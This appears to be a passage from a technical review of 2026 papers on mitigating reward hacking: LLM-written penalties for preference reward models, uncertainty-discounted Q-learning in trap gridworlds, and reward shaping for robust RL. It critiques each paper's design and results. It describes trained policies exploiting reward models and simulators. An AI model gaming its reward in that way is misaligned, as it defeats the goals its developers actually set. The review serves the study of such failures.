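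Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, have a language model read answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and the results improved. The penalties bring in information from outside the reward model, which is necessary according to Afrin and Shihab's argument.

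Baldo and colleagues note that developers have moved from preference models towards rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correctly answering a mathematics problem. Learned rewards still matter where no such check exists.

### Discounting rewards on which people disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement between Q-value networks with disagreement between human raters. The program chooses the action with the highest

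J = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

where μ is the average Q-value, σₘ is the standard deviation across five networks and σₕ is the standard deviation across three simulated raters. With the settings in the paper, the divisor is 1 + σₘ + σₕ.

Division penalizes uncertainty only when values are positive. If a well-known action is worth −2 and an uncertain one −3, dividing the uncertain action's value by 2 raises it to −1.5 and makes it the preferred choice.

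The main tests use grids with traps. A trap appears to earn 4 points but harms the true objective, the goal earns 10, and each step costs 0.1. On the 6×6 grid, Singha ran each version ten times:

| Version | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16.2 |
| Both uncertainties computed, no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting by rater disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting by network disagreement only | 4 |
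| Discounting by both | 0 |

On the 10×10 grid, the full method made 274 trap visits in the last 100 episodes, 93.6% fewer than DQN's 4,289.5. CQL, CPO and TRPO did no better than DQN.

The simulated raters make this test much easier than a real one. The third rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so σₕ averages roughly 0.6 at a trap and 0.2 elsewhere. In effect, σₕ indicates where the traps are, and the competing methods do not receive this signal. If people confidently approved of a trap, σₕ would be low there.

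A program can also avoid traps without completing the task. On the 10×10 grid, a program would earn about 11 points from 2.74 trap visits per episode and lose 8 over 80 steps. If it also reached the goal each time, it would average at least 13, but the reported average is 1.23, which suggests it rarely reached the goal. The figures for the 6×6 grid conflict. The observed return of 9.1 fits a direct walk to the goal, but the true return of −4.0 is what a program would get for wandering for all 40 steps without reaching it.

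Singha also compared the method with PPO and SAC on Hopper and Walker2d. On Walker2d, the method's return stayed near 110. Singha treats this as stable walking because a reference policy penalized for jerky movement scored 108. The baselines reached about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting the simulator. But PPO can score more than 2,800 on this robot, so 350 may only reflect a modest improvement in walking. The method's return near 110 could also mean that it had learned very little.

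### Shifting the reward during training

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, plan for the worst reward function in a set of plausible ones. They point out that many reward functions in such a set differ without affecting which policy is best. For any function Φ of the state, adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to every reward changes the return of all policies by the same amount. An adversary searching for the worst reward can waste effort on these differences. The researchers train a network to find this part of the reward and subtract it before training the policy.

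The baselines are PPO with either a bonus for varied actions (the entropy version) or a penalty for departing from a reference policy (the KL version). Both are themselves robust methods, since each is mathematically equivalent to planning for the worst reward in a particular set. With the ordinary reward, the new method scored 9% to 108% higher across all eight environments (five simulated robots, two Atari games and a robotic hand). These results show that one robust method performs better than another when the reward is correct.

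A separate test does examine wrong rewards. During training, the researchers added random shifts that could make walking backwards profitable, then scored the policies on the original reward. The table shows Walker2d with the entropy version and five seeds:

| | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Return without shifts | 2,862 | 3,386 |
| Return with a shift radius of 3 | −260 | −188 |
| Loss | 3,122 | 3,574 |

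The new method scored higher in both conditions, but its score fell at least as much as the other method's, and neither policy could still walk forwards usefully. On Hopper and Humanoid, the returns fell less, and the new method scored higher at every size of shift.

A further experiment supports the explanation for the lead. When the researchers gradually restored the part of the reward they had removed, the Walker2d return fell at each step, from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and −260. That part cannot change which policy is best, so removing it must have made training easier.

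The comparison doesn't include a baseline without a bonus or penalty, so it cannot show how much planning for wrong rewards helps. The user also decides in advance how much error to allow for, as with the robust planners that guard against a changed environment, and the method doesn't estimate which rewards are doubtful.
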